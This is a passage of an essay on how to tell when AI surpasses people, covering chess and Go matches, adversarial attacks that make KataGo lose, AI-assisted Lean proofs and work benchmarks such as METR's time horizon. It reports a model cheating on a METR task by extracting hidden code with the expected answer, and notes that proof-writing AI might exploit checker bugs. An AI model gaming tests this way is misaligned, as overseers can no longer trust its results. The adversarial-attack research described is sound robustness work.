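| 1996 | Deep Blue v Kasparov | 2 of 6 | 2915 ± 200 | 2610 ± 235 |
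| 1997 | Deep Blue v Kasparov | 3.5 of 6 | 2850 ± 190 | 2585 ± 260 |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz v Kramnik | 4 of 8 | 3055 ± 140 | 2885 ± 155 |
| 2003 | Deep Junior v Kasparov | 3 of 6 | 2855 ± 275 | 2750 ± 305 |
| 2003 | Fritz X3D v Kasparov | 2 of 4 | 2955 ± 175 | 2475 ± 395 |
| 2004 | Bilbao, three programs | 8.5 of 12 | – | – |
| 2005 | Hydra v Adams | 5.5 of 6 | 3160 ± 115 | 2825 ± 175 |
| 2005 | Bilbao, three programs | 8 of 12 | – | – |
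| 2006 | Deep Fritz v Kramnik | 4 of 6 | 2985 ± 160 | 2740 ± 265 |

In 2002 and 2003, chess programs scored 9 points out of 18 against human players. From 2004 to 2006 they scored 26 out of 36, or 72%, which is more than three standard errors above an even score. This corresponds to a lead of about 165 rating points. The lead is an average over several programs and several players, most of whom were weaker than Kasparov, who retired in 2005 without playing Hydra.

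The last two columns are Regan's ratings of the moves, regardless of who won. He compared each move with the choices of a strong later program, Rybka 3. (Other researchers have used weaker programs to rank world champions in a similar way.) The machine came out ahead in Regan's ratings every time, even in 1996, when Kasparov won comfortably. Regan acknowledges that the method measures similarity to Rybka, so it probably favours moves typical of a computer.

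Later results left little doubt. Regan lists a 2009 tournament in which Pocket Fritz, a program running on a phone, scored 9.5 out of 10. In 2005, David Levy, an expert on computer chess, had suggested that people should start a pawn ahead once even games became hopeless. By 2015 the program Komodo was giving grandmasters this kind of advantage in *material odds* matches (Gersenson, 2015, *Komodo 9 odds matches against GMs*). Such a handicap makes the result uncertain again, so it can show how large the program's lead has become.

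### Why the forecast failed

Sonas was right that the top players and the machines were level in 2003, but he had weak grounds for inferring that they were improving at the same rate. If the machines had moved from 50 rating points behind the best players to 50 ahead, their expected score would have risen only from 43% to 57%. An average over 18 games has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the results could easily have looked even despite a change of this size.

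Humans and computers also improved in different ways. The best players had learned to close up the position with pawns, which left the machine's pieces little room and made its calculation less useful. They also studied a program's habits before a match. These methods could bring a large one-time gain, but programmers could respond to them, and IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005) reported that programmers were learning how. Computers also kept getting faster.

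Sonas knew that the top programs on the best-known list of computer ratings were gaining about 70 points a year, 40 from hardware and 30 from software. He doubted, with good reason, that this gain would carry over to games against people. A program that searches 17 moves ahead finds everything that one searching 15 moves ahead finds, and more. That advantage decides games between programs, but it matters less against a person, who doesn't look nearly that far ahead. Some of the software gain also came from finding holes in older programs' opening libraries. But if even half of the total gain had carried over, three years would have added 105 points, enough to raise an even score against people to about 65%.

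The forecast stayed popular for a while. Coding Horror's *Chess*, a blog post written after Hydra's victory, quotes Sonas at length and agrees that the world's 200 best players were not falling behind computers.

### Linking two sets of ratings

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* compares ratings instead of using matches between humans and programs. It dates the crossing to 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association. The highest human rating at that time was Kasparov's peak of 2851.

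Most of the games behind the Swedish list were between programs, and such games show only how the programs' ratings differ from one another. Adding 500 points to every program's rating would leave the predictions for those games unchanged. Only games between programs and people can connect the programs' ratings to human ratings.

For years the Swedish rating list for chess programs relied on only 337 games against human players, all Swedish, from 1987 to 1991, when the programs were far weaker. By 2000 its top ratings were clearly too high. The association that publishes the list compared them with about 100 more recent games, against people whose average rating was below 2400, and lowered the whole list by 100 points. Between July 2003 and 2006 the highest rating rose by about 100 points, so another error of that size would move the date of the crossing by about three years.

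A single correction also assumes that a lead of 100 points means the same in both kinds of game. *Computers vs computers and humans* (Sonas, 2003) reports signs that it does not. The program Shredder scored 8.5 out of 10 in each of two tournaments at the same place in Argentina. Its opponents were on average 120 points weaker in one of them, so it earned a rating of about 2620 there and 2740 in the other. More generally, computers did better than expected against the strongest people and worse than expected against much weaker ones.

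Donninger (2003), in *Does Kasparov play 2800 Elo against a computer?*, replied that the Elo model underestimates weaker players' chances, since a grandmaster needs a considerable advantage to win a game. Donninger, a statistician who wrote one of the programs Sonas had rated, Brutus, also complained that Sonas gave no margins of error. Brutus had played 11 games against rated people. Near an even score, that leaves a standard error of about 84 points, far more than most of the differences between the top programs.

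Donninger also asked whether Kasparov plays at his usual level against a machine. Some players did much better against computers than their ratings predicted. A single rating per player cannot reflect this, because the expected score depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings.

### AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Go has far more possible positions than chess. When Hydra beat Adams at chess, amateurs could still beat the best Go programs.

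In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, 4–1 in Seoul. If the two had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have had about a 19% chance of winning at least four of the five games, so this match was also weak evidence by itself.

The most famous moment came at move 37 of the second game, when AlphaGo played a stone unusually far from the edge. One English-language commentator called the move very strange, and the other thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a person would play it about once in 10,000 times. Fan Hui, a professional player whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 a few months before, found it inhuman at first but came to think it beautiful. AlphaGo won the game, which shows that the experts' first reaction was not a reliable guide. The win does not prove that move 37 was the best move, since a strong player can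 win despite a poor one.

Lee won the fourth game after playing an unexpected move, the 78th of the game. According to Demis Hassabis, AlphaGo made a mistake on the next move and did not detect it until around move 87.

The better evidence came from longer runs of games. Around the New Year of 2017, an improved version of AlphaGo, playing online under the name Master, won all 60 of its completed games against top professionals. A player with less than a 95% chance of winning each game would have less than a 5% chance of winning all 60. A 95% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of more than 500 Elo points. These were fast games, which favour a machine, but in May 2017 AlphaGo also beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 at a much slower pace.

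AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described later that year, learned only by playing against itself. It won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee and 89–11 against Master. People accepted without a public match that it was stronger than any human player, because it beat Master and Master had beaten every human it played. Elo ratings rely on the same reasoning, which fails when A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, but C tends to beat A.

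Human play also changed. A 2023 study by Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a Go program to estimate how much each of 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021 helped or hurt the player's chance of winning. The quality of moves had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo appeared, and players tried new moves more often. This suggests that people could learn useful things from the machines' unfamiliar moves. But because a program rated the moves, a player who had merely memorised the openings that programs prefer would also appear to have improved.

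### Beating a superhuman program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a program that beats every professional can still lose to a much weaker player. To attack KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, Wang's group trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a fixed copy of it. The adversary could query KataGo's response to any position but had no access to the network's internals, and in the games it could only place stones or pass like any other player.

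KataGo plays better when it examines more positions before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 positions per move it is much stronger than any person. At that setting, an adversary trained to beat it won 97.3% of 1,000 games. The adversary still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo examined a million positions per move, and 72% of 50 when it examined ten million. Examining ten million positions can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

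Even amateurs beat the adversary at Go. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and that estimate often drops only one move before it loses the ring. An ordinary player can see the threat and avoid it.

A score of 97.3% would put the adversary more than 600 rating points above KataGo, which is far above the best professionals. Yet the adversary is weaker than amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can fit all three results, so the reasoning that placed AlphaGo Zero above everyone holds only if nobody is looking for a particular opponent's weakness.

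One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned to exploit the weakness himself by studying the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, he then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the method against several other leading programs.

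KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the attack to its training, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. With further training, the adversary recovered to 47% at 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly, training new attackers against each:

| Defence | Attacker's wins | Positions KataGo or its replacement examined per move |
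|---|---|---|
| Examples of the attack in training, December 2023 version | 91% | 512 |
| The same version, different attacker | 65% | 4,096 |
| Examples in training, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of new attacks and new defences | 81% | 512 |
| The same program, different attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
| A new program with a different network design (a vision transformer) | 78% | 65,536 |

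The first of these attacks tricks KataGo into giving away two stones for nothing, after which a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. The others again involved a ring of stones. The different network design was meant to test whether the flaw came from KataGo's kind of network, and the result makes that unlikely. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the flaw comes from self-play training, in which a program meets only an opponent with the same blind spots.

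The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096, and each defence worked well against the attack it was designed for. But the programs could not recognise small variations on the ring trick, as a person can after understanding it once.

### Better on average or unbeatable

"Superhuman" could mean that a program beats people in ordinary games or that no person can beat it. In 2023, KataGo easily met the first standard but clearly failed the second. The second is too strict as a general rule, since even a world champion can overlook a checkmate in one move and still be champion. The copies of KataGo in these experiments also could not learn between games, while a person who lost to the ring trick would be ready for it the next day.

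Tseng and colleagues propose an intermediate standard called *human robustness*, which requires that nobody be able to make the program lose through a blunder that a person would not make. This standard fits the idea of dominance. A program that misjudges rings of stones does not have dominance because it is worse than an amateur at one part of Go, though it may be better at almost everything else, which matters more for most purposes.

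It is less clear whether the exploit counts as a human victory. People, many of them professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had found the flaw. A program found it after training that would have taken a single graphics processor about six years. People then understood the trick and carried it out themselves. So the exploit is evidence of what people can do with a machine's help, but much weaker evidence of what they would have discovered alone.

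The right standard depends on the opponents. Average strength is a good guide for someone who wants a training partner or an analysis of a game, but not when others have a reason to search for mistakes, as they do with a program that approves payments or guards a network. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But Tseng and colleagues expect defending programs against such attacks to be harder in most other settings, because the rules of Go are simple, the opponent can only place stones, and the programs are far ahead of people.

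### What made recognition possible

People could agree that machines had surpassed humans at chess and Go partly because the two sides play each other directly. Each player makes the task harder for the other, so the test stays difficult as players improve. Most intellectual work has no such opponent. A mathematician and a model can race to prove a theorem, but neither can make the other's proof harder. Negotiations and lawsuits are closer to games, although a weaker lawyer may win by having the better case.

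The result of a game is also clear to people who could never have played it. A beginner can check that a king is in checkmate, and nobody had to understand AlphaGo's move 37 to know who won. It is much harder to tell which of two economic policies or history books is better. A statistician can turn people's votes on pairs of essays into Elo ratings, but those ratings measure how well each writer pleases the voters.

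Playing more games turned suggestive results into strong evidence. Master's 60 games were more informative than AlphaGo's five against Lee, and Sonas's forecast went wrong largely because the top players had played so few games against machines. Short tasks such as the games in ARC-AGI-3 also allow many trials. But the Riemann hypothesis can be proved for the first time only once, and comparing people and machines on a large sample of ten-year projects would take decades.

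Finally, both sides had agreed on the rules, though even in chess they had to negotiate practice copies, opening libraries and thinking time. The first attack that Wang and colleagues found against KataGo tricked it into passing too early under scoring rules designed for computers, and the attack's value as evidence depends on whether those are the right rules. The rules also define what the game includes, so a chess rating covers all of chess. Nobody has agreed on a list of tasks for testing general intelligence, or on a budget of time and money.

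## Solutions to open mathematical problems

Mathematics has no opponent to keep a test difficult, but, as in chess, people can often check an answer they could never have found. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes a while, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to confirm that they work. The gap between finding and checking can be far wider with proofs. Mathematicians looked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, and computers checked one in about a day.

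An open problem has no known solution for a model to memorise during training. The test's author does not need to be able to solve it either, so a solution can be evidence of ability beyond the human range.

### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians normally write proofs in a mixture of words and symbols, and other mathematicians decide whether each step follows. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck", because no researcher can personally verify every result. Lean, a programming language introduced in 2013, lets a computer check each step instead.

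In *Lean*, Leonardo de Moura (2026), who created the proof checker of that name, gives the example of proving that the square of an odd number is odd. He first defines *n* as odd if there is a whole number *k*, zero or more, such that *n* = 2*k* + 1. The proof then has to find a whole number that can serve as *k* for *n*². Multiplying out gives *n*² = 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1 = 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1, so that number is 2*k*² + 2*k*. Lean accepts each step only if it follows from the definitions, the axioms, and theorems it has already checked. A small program called the kernel makes the final check, and other programs can repeat it on an exported copy of the proof. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls this kind of checking far more stringent than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

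But Lean cannot check whether a definition is the one people meant. If someone mistyped the condition as *n* = *k* + 1, every positive whole number would count as odd. Lean would still accept a proof, because (*k* + 1)² = (*k*² + 2*k*) + 1, but the theorem would only mean that the square of a positive number is positive. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, people must still do the crucial step of making sure that the formal statement is equivalent to what mathematicians set out to prove.

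The checker can also have bugs. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits showed that a bug in Lean let it accept a short, invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (Trail of Bits, *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, which affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Such bugs matter more when an AI writes the proof, because a system trained to get proofs accepted might learn to exploit them.

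### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, a formula whose zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with the company's AI, Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

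The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the hypothesis exactly as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll described that statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), before any proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have made the problem easier by changing the statement.

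Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, also accepted the proof. If six checkers each had an independent 1% chance of accepting a particular false proof, the chance of all six accepting it would be one in a trillion. The true chance is higher because people who write checkers may share a misunderstanding. To guard against this, two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

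In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) repeated the main checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors or hidden assumptions. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, some 220 times shorter than the original. Six checkers accepted this version too.

Alpöge guided the work. His timeline, as summarised in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), runs from 6 October to 16 November, about six weeks, and begins with a result that OpenAI had announced. It gives dates but not the number of agents or hours.

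### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes problem is to determine whether a smooth flow of fluid can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The official description has four versions of the problem. Proving either of the first two would rule out breakdown in the given setting, while proving either of the last two would show that it can happen.

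OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that staff set groups of AI agents to work on all the open prize problems after hearing rumours on 1 September that two had been solved. Different groups received different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. Nearly 100 agents also tried an easier problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They found a breakdown after about 50 hours, so the staff moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.

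The staff occasionally used another AI tool to collect the best ideas from each group and passed them to the other groups. About 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents proved that a fluid can break down under a smooth outside force. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing had cost several million dollars.

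In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, announced what Williams calls a stronger solution. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in a post that month that their proof relied heavily on AI, needed no outside force and had a version that a computer could check.

### The four-dimensional sphere

The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture held that any smooth space that can be continuously deformed into a four-dimensional sphere can also be deformed into it smoothly, without creases. In six papers dated 4 December, OpenAI disproved it by constructing "exotic" spheres for which this is impossible.

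The papers contain two arguments. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, points out that one follows a programme Morrison helped develop, using tools called lasagna modules. Only the other has a Lean proof. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) adds that the Lean proof covers a single exotic sphere, while the papers claim that infinitely many exist. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, but checking the larger claim still depends on people reading the papers.

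According to *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), OpenAI is the papers' only named author, so they do not show which people guided the model. It is also too early to compare the effort with the 88 hours that Navier–Stokes took.

### How much the people contributed

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks Alpöge's part was essential. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he writes that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have found the proof alone, and that an AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. Alpöge gives Claude more credit. He writes that he steered the work to the right starting point, by analogy with a simpler case, but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

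In August, Anthropic staff had asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis, which was roughly a control experiment. It failed but found a related new result. The failure fits Marcus's view, but other things may also have changed by November, including the model and the published results it could use. A better test would be to run the November model many times without Alpöge, and then with other mathematicians in his place.

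Even without such a test, the proof shows that Claude probably contributed something that human colleagues could not have supplied, at least not as quickly. Alpöge could always have worked with the best number theorists alive, and generations of experts had worked on the problem together without solving it. This does not imply that Claude would do better than people at choosing a promising approach. Alessandro Maria Masullo has also drafted a rival proof of more than 900 pages without AI, though he says it still has problems. If he can repair it, the case for Claude's contribution will be weaker, because people were closer to the answer than they seemed.

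In The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026), OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compared the staff's role in the Navier–Stokes work to that of a bumble bee carrying information between groups. Much of that work looks easier to automate than Alpöge's. But the staff also decided which problem to pursue, with help from the rumours. Hearing that someone has solved a problem suggests that it is within reach. In this case the rumour was wrong, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a version of the Euler problem, not the prize problem.

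Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had also adopted their method. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's proof follows a similar method, and that Bubeck denied using the pair's work. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw that work before it was released, but that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Unsolved problems guard against memorised answers better than benchmarks do, but imperfectly, because a model may have learned from unpublished partial solutions.

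There is less doubt that both AI-assisted teams started from earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The two had developed a way to build a breakdown from an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved flow, but their outside force was not smooth enough to meet the prize conditions. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story. Starting from their work does not mean the last step was easy. Mathematicians also build on one another's ideas, and experts had known about the method for several years without managing to take that step.

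### One mathematician or a profession

As calculated in the first section, 10,000 agents working for 88 hours put in about 440 working years. If the computing cost $4 million and a mathematician costs $200,000 a year, the same money would have paid one mathematician for only 20 years. If an average of only ten mathematicians had worked on the problem full time since 1934, when it took its modern form, they had already spent 920 working years on it.

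The profession's 920 years and the agents' 440 are not directly comparable, because the agents could read what the profession had published. The September result shows that the agents could add a step the profession had not managed to add.

The Euler result is better evidence of how agents compare with individual mathematicians. Nearly 100 agents worked for 50 hours, which comes to at most 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years. One mathematician might spend about that long on a hard problem. The Euler problem was itself a major one, and many excellent mathematicians had spent longer on it.

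The number of agents matters less to someone who wants to know whether the whole system surpasses people. If 10,000 agents count as one intellect, as Bostrom's definition allows, the fair comparison is with a large research community, which the agents beat on these few problems.

### Which problems were tried

The number of problems AI systems solve means little unless we know how many they attempted. If a lab tries 1,000 problems and announces the ten it solves, those ten may have been unusually easy for machines. In October OpenAI released 706 results at once, but a list of successes like this doesn't show how often its models fail.

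The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Earlier forecasts also show that people expected it to be hard to prove. Williams reports that Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and days before the announcement a forecasting website pointed to about 2035.

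### What a correct proof leaves out

Lean can confirm that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand it. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Riemann proof: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein's 265-page guide, a working draft written with three AI systems, still rests on 13 statements that it does not prove. Buckmaster said that the first AI-written proof Alpöge sent him for the Euler problem was the most horrendous he had ever read.

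Tao thinks mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining it and finding the right proof. He compares AI solutions to machines that lift weights for you at the gym, because people often learn from the effort of solving a problem. If mathematics includes this explanatory work, the 2026 results show machines ahead of people at only part of it. Yates gives more weight to the discovery itself and sees the proof as the moment when AI overtook people in this field.

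### Fields without proofs

AI has progressed in mathematics partly because computers can check the answers. In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to success. A checker like Lean can mark millions of attempts consistently, regardless of how persuasively they are written. The Straits Times notes that reinforcement learning suits mathematics very well but is difficult to apply to philosophy, ethics or creative writing, where nobody can define a right answer so precisely.

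Yudkowsky expects the methods to carry over to "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. (The next section covers AI agents' attempts at machine-learning research.) Williams raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The two views are compatible, since nobody can test a wedding plan a million times. The errors with coffee mugs already show that a model's skill in mathematics need not carry over to other tasks.

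### The 1911 test

An AI system working on the Riemann hypothesis would start with a question that people had already formulated. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a test in which the system would also have to find the right ideas. It would be trained only on what people knew in 1911, to see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915 (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*, 2026).

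A judge could check part of the answer against a fact that astronomers already knew. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) In general relativity, the extra shift per orbit, in radians, is:

Δ*φ* = 6π*GM* ÷ (*c*² × *a* × (1 − *e*²))

For the Sun, *GM* ÷ *c*² is about 1.48 km. Mercury's average distance *a* is 57.9 million km and its orbit has an eccentricity *e* of 0.206, so the shift is about 0.10 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds without adjusting any number to fit.

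Success would be strong evidence that a system can invent a theory, not only prove a conjecture. But matching one of the greatest achievements of a single person would not show that the system surpasses people. The system would also have a head start, because by 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and the geometry he would need was in print.

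It would be hard to test fairly whether an AI system trained only on text from before 1911 could discover general relativity. A footnote added later or a misdated book in the training data could reveal the theory, and so could a question that mentions curved space. If the system proposed 10,000 theories and a modern physicist picked out the right one, the physicist would have supplied much of the insight. The selection would have to rely on evidence available in 1911, such as Mercury's orbit. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on.

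Researchers at the University of Zurich and elsewhere have trained small models for historical research, called Ranke-4B, only on old texts. The models learned from about 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), fewer than the 130 billion that OpenAI's agents produced while solving Navier–Stokes. The earliest version's training texts end in 1913, when Einstein and Marcel Grossmann published an early draft of general relativity, so it would be too late for Hassabis's test.

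## Paid work, AI research and economic statistics

Clients who pay for a floor plan or an advertisement decide whether it is good enough, so researchers can compare an AI system's version with a professional's and judge whether a client would accept it. They rely on judgment because no program can check such work the way Lean checks a proof. OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and this kind of evidence is needed to tell whether a system meets that definition.

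### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of 240 projects in fields including animation, product design, architecture, video games and data analysis. Most are jobs that freelancers had already done. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, recruited 358 experienced freelancers, bought 550 samples of their past work and discarded more than half. Each project has a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The projects took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours.

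The AI system receives the brief and the files. A trained grader then compares its result with the professional's and decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the AI's work is acceptable and at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards. When graders judged the work as a whole instead, they agreed with one another more than 94% of the time.

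In October 2025 the best system had an automation rate of 2.5%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for the model of that name, released in November 2026, and 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The rate is measured on 230 private projects, so the best result rose from about 6 projects to about 95. The new figure has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so luck cannot explain the rise.

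A person would not necessarily score 100% either. Ties count as successes, so if two freelancers are equally good and the graders call half of their comparisons ties, each will score 75%. Nobody has measured how a second freelancer would do on these projects. But Fable 5.2 did worse than the professional on 58.7% of them and better on at most 41.3%, so it is still behind these professionals, although they may have chosen to sell some of their better work.

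The rate also counts a $20 job and a $10,000 job equally. Half the projects cost $200 or less, so a system that completed only those would earn at most about a sixth of the total value of $144,000. The benchmark leaves out work that requires talking to people or waiting months to see results, and many jobs involve such work.

### Tasks from 44 occupations

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses separate professional tasks instead of whole projects. The tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote them, based on their own work. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the models' results with a professional's, without knowing which was which.

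In the original study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. GPT-5.4 therefore lost 17% of its comparisons, and it won more often than it lost unless experts judged about two thirds of them to be ties. It had probably surpassed the professionals on these tasks.

In October 2025, the best systems matched professionals on nearly half of GDPval's tasks and on one in forty freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues explain that GDPval concentrates on work that many professions share, such as writing, web searches and administration. A lawyer writes a lot but also has to find out what the client wants, and a model given complete instructions can skip that step.

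In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy. Their benchmark concentrates on fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading. This makes sense for tracking new models, but it could favour AI in a comparison with people by leaving out work that AI is less suited to.

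### METR's time horizon

A third approach measures the length of the tasks a system can complete. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person, and a system's *time horizon* is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. The system itself usually takes much less time.

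METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes an average of the successful times. It then runs the AI on each task about six times and fits a curve. One version, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, use as their starting point, amounts to:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *β* × log₂(*H* ÷ *t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *H* is the horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success declines. The first logarithm is natural. When *t* equals *H*, the right side is zero and *p* is 50%. With a *β* of 0.6 and a horizon of 40 hours, the system would succeed on 96% of one-hour tasks, 80% of 8-hour tasks and 35% of 80-hour tasks.

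Success rates on individual tasks vary widely around that 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When a system's abilities are uneven, its horizon is therefore partly an average over tasks it can do and tasks it can't.

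By May 2026 METR's tasks were too easy for the leading models, and METR warned that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the work, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

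Estimates near the top of the range can be very uncertain. When METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours early in the year, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval was wide because the task set had few long tasks and the model had nearly saturated it. Even so, Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that progress had been faster than expected. In January, Cotra had given a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of 2026.

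The human completion times add further uncertainty. Nguyen and Fithian examined 228 tasks and found that 29% of the times were experts' estimates, because people had not completed those tasks often enough for a reliable measurement. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that an error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. If the estimate were 40 hours, the true horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time is much more reliable because an error that affects all the horizons equally does not change how fast they grow. It changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

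People fail some of the tasks too, so a horizon doesn't show when a system overtakes people. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* instead estimates the task length at which a model's success rate equals people's. That length depends heavily on how hard the people were trying. If better-motivated people would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks, it falls to 35.9 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

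Nguyen and Fithian also question what a longer horizon means. They find that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Extending an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Another problem is cheating. In June METR (2026) reported that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted attempts to exploit the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. Counting such runs as failures may understate what the model could have done without cheating, but counting them as successes measures a different skill.

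The most common criticism is that the tasks are too tidy. Each has clear instructions and a program that marks the result, and the people whose times set the human baseline knew no more about the background than a new employee would. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share the chart as a sign that AI will soon replace office workers. METR itself says that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's daily work, and that horizons vary greatly between fields.

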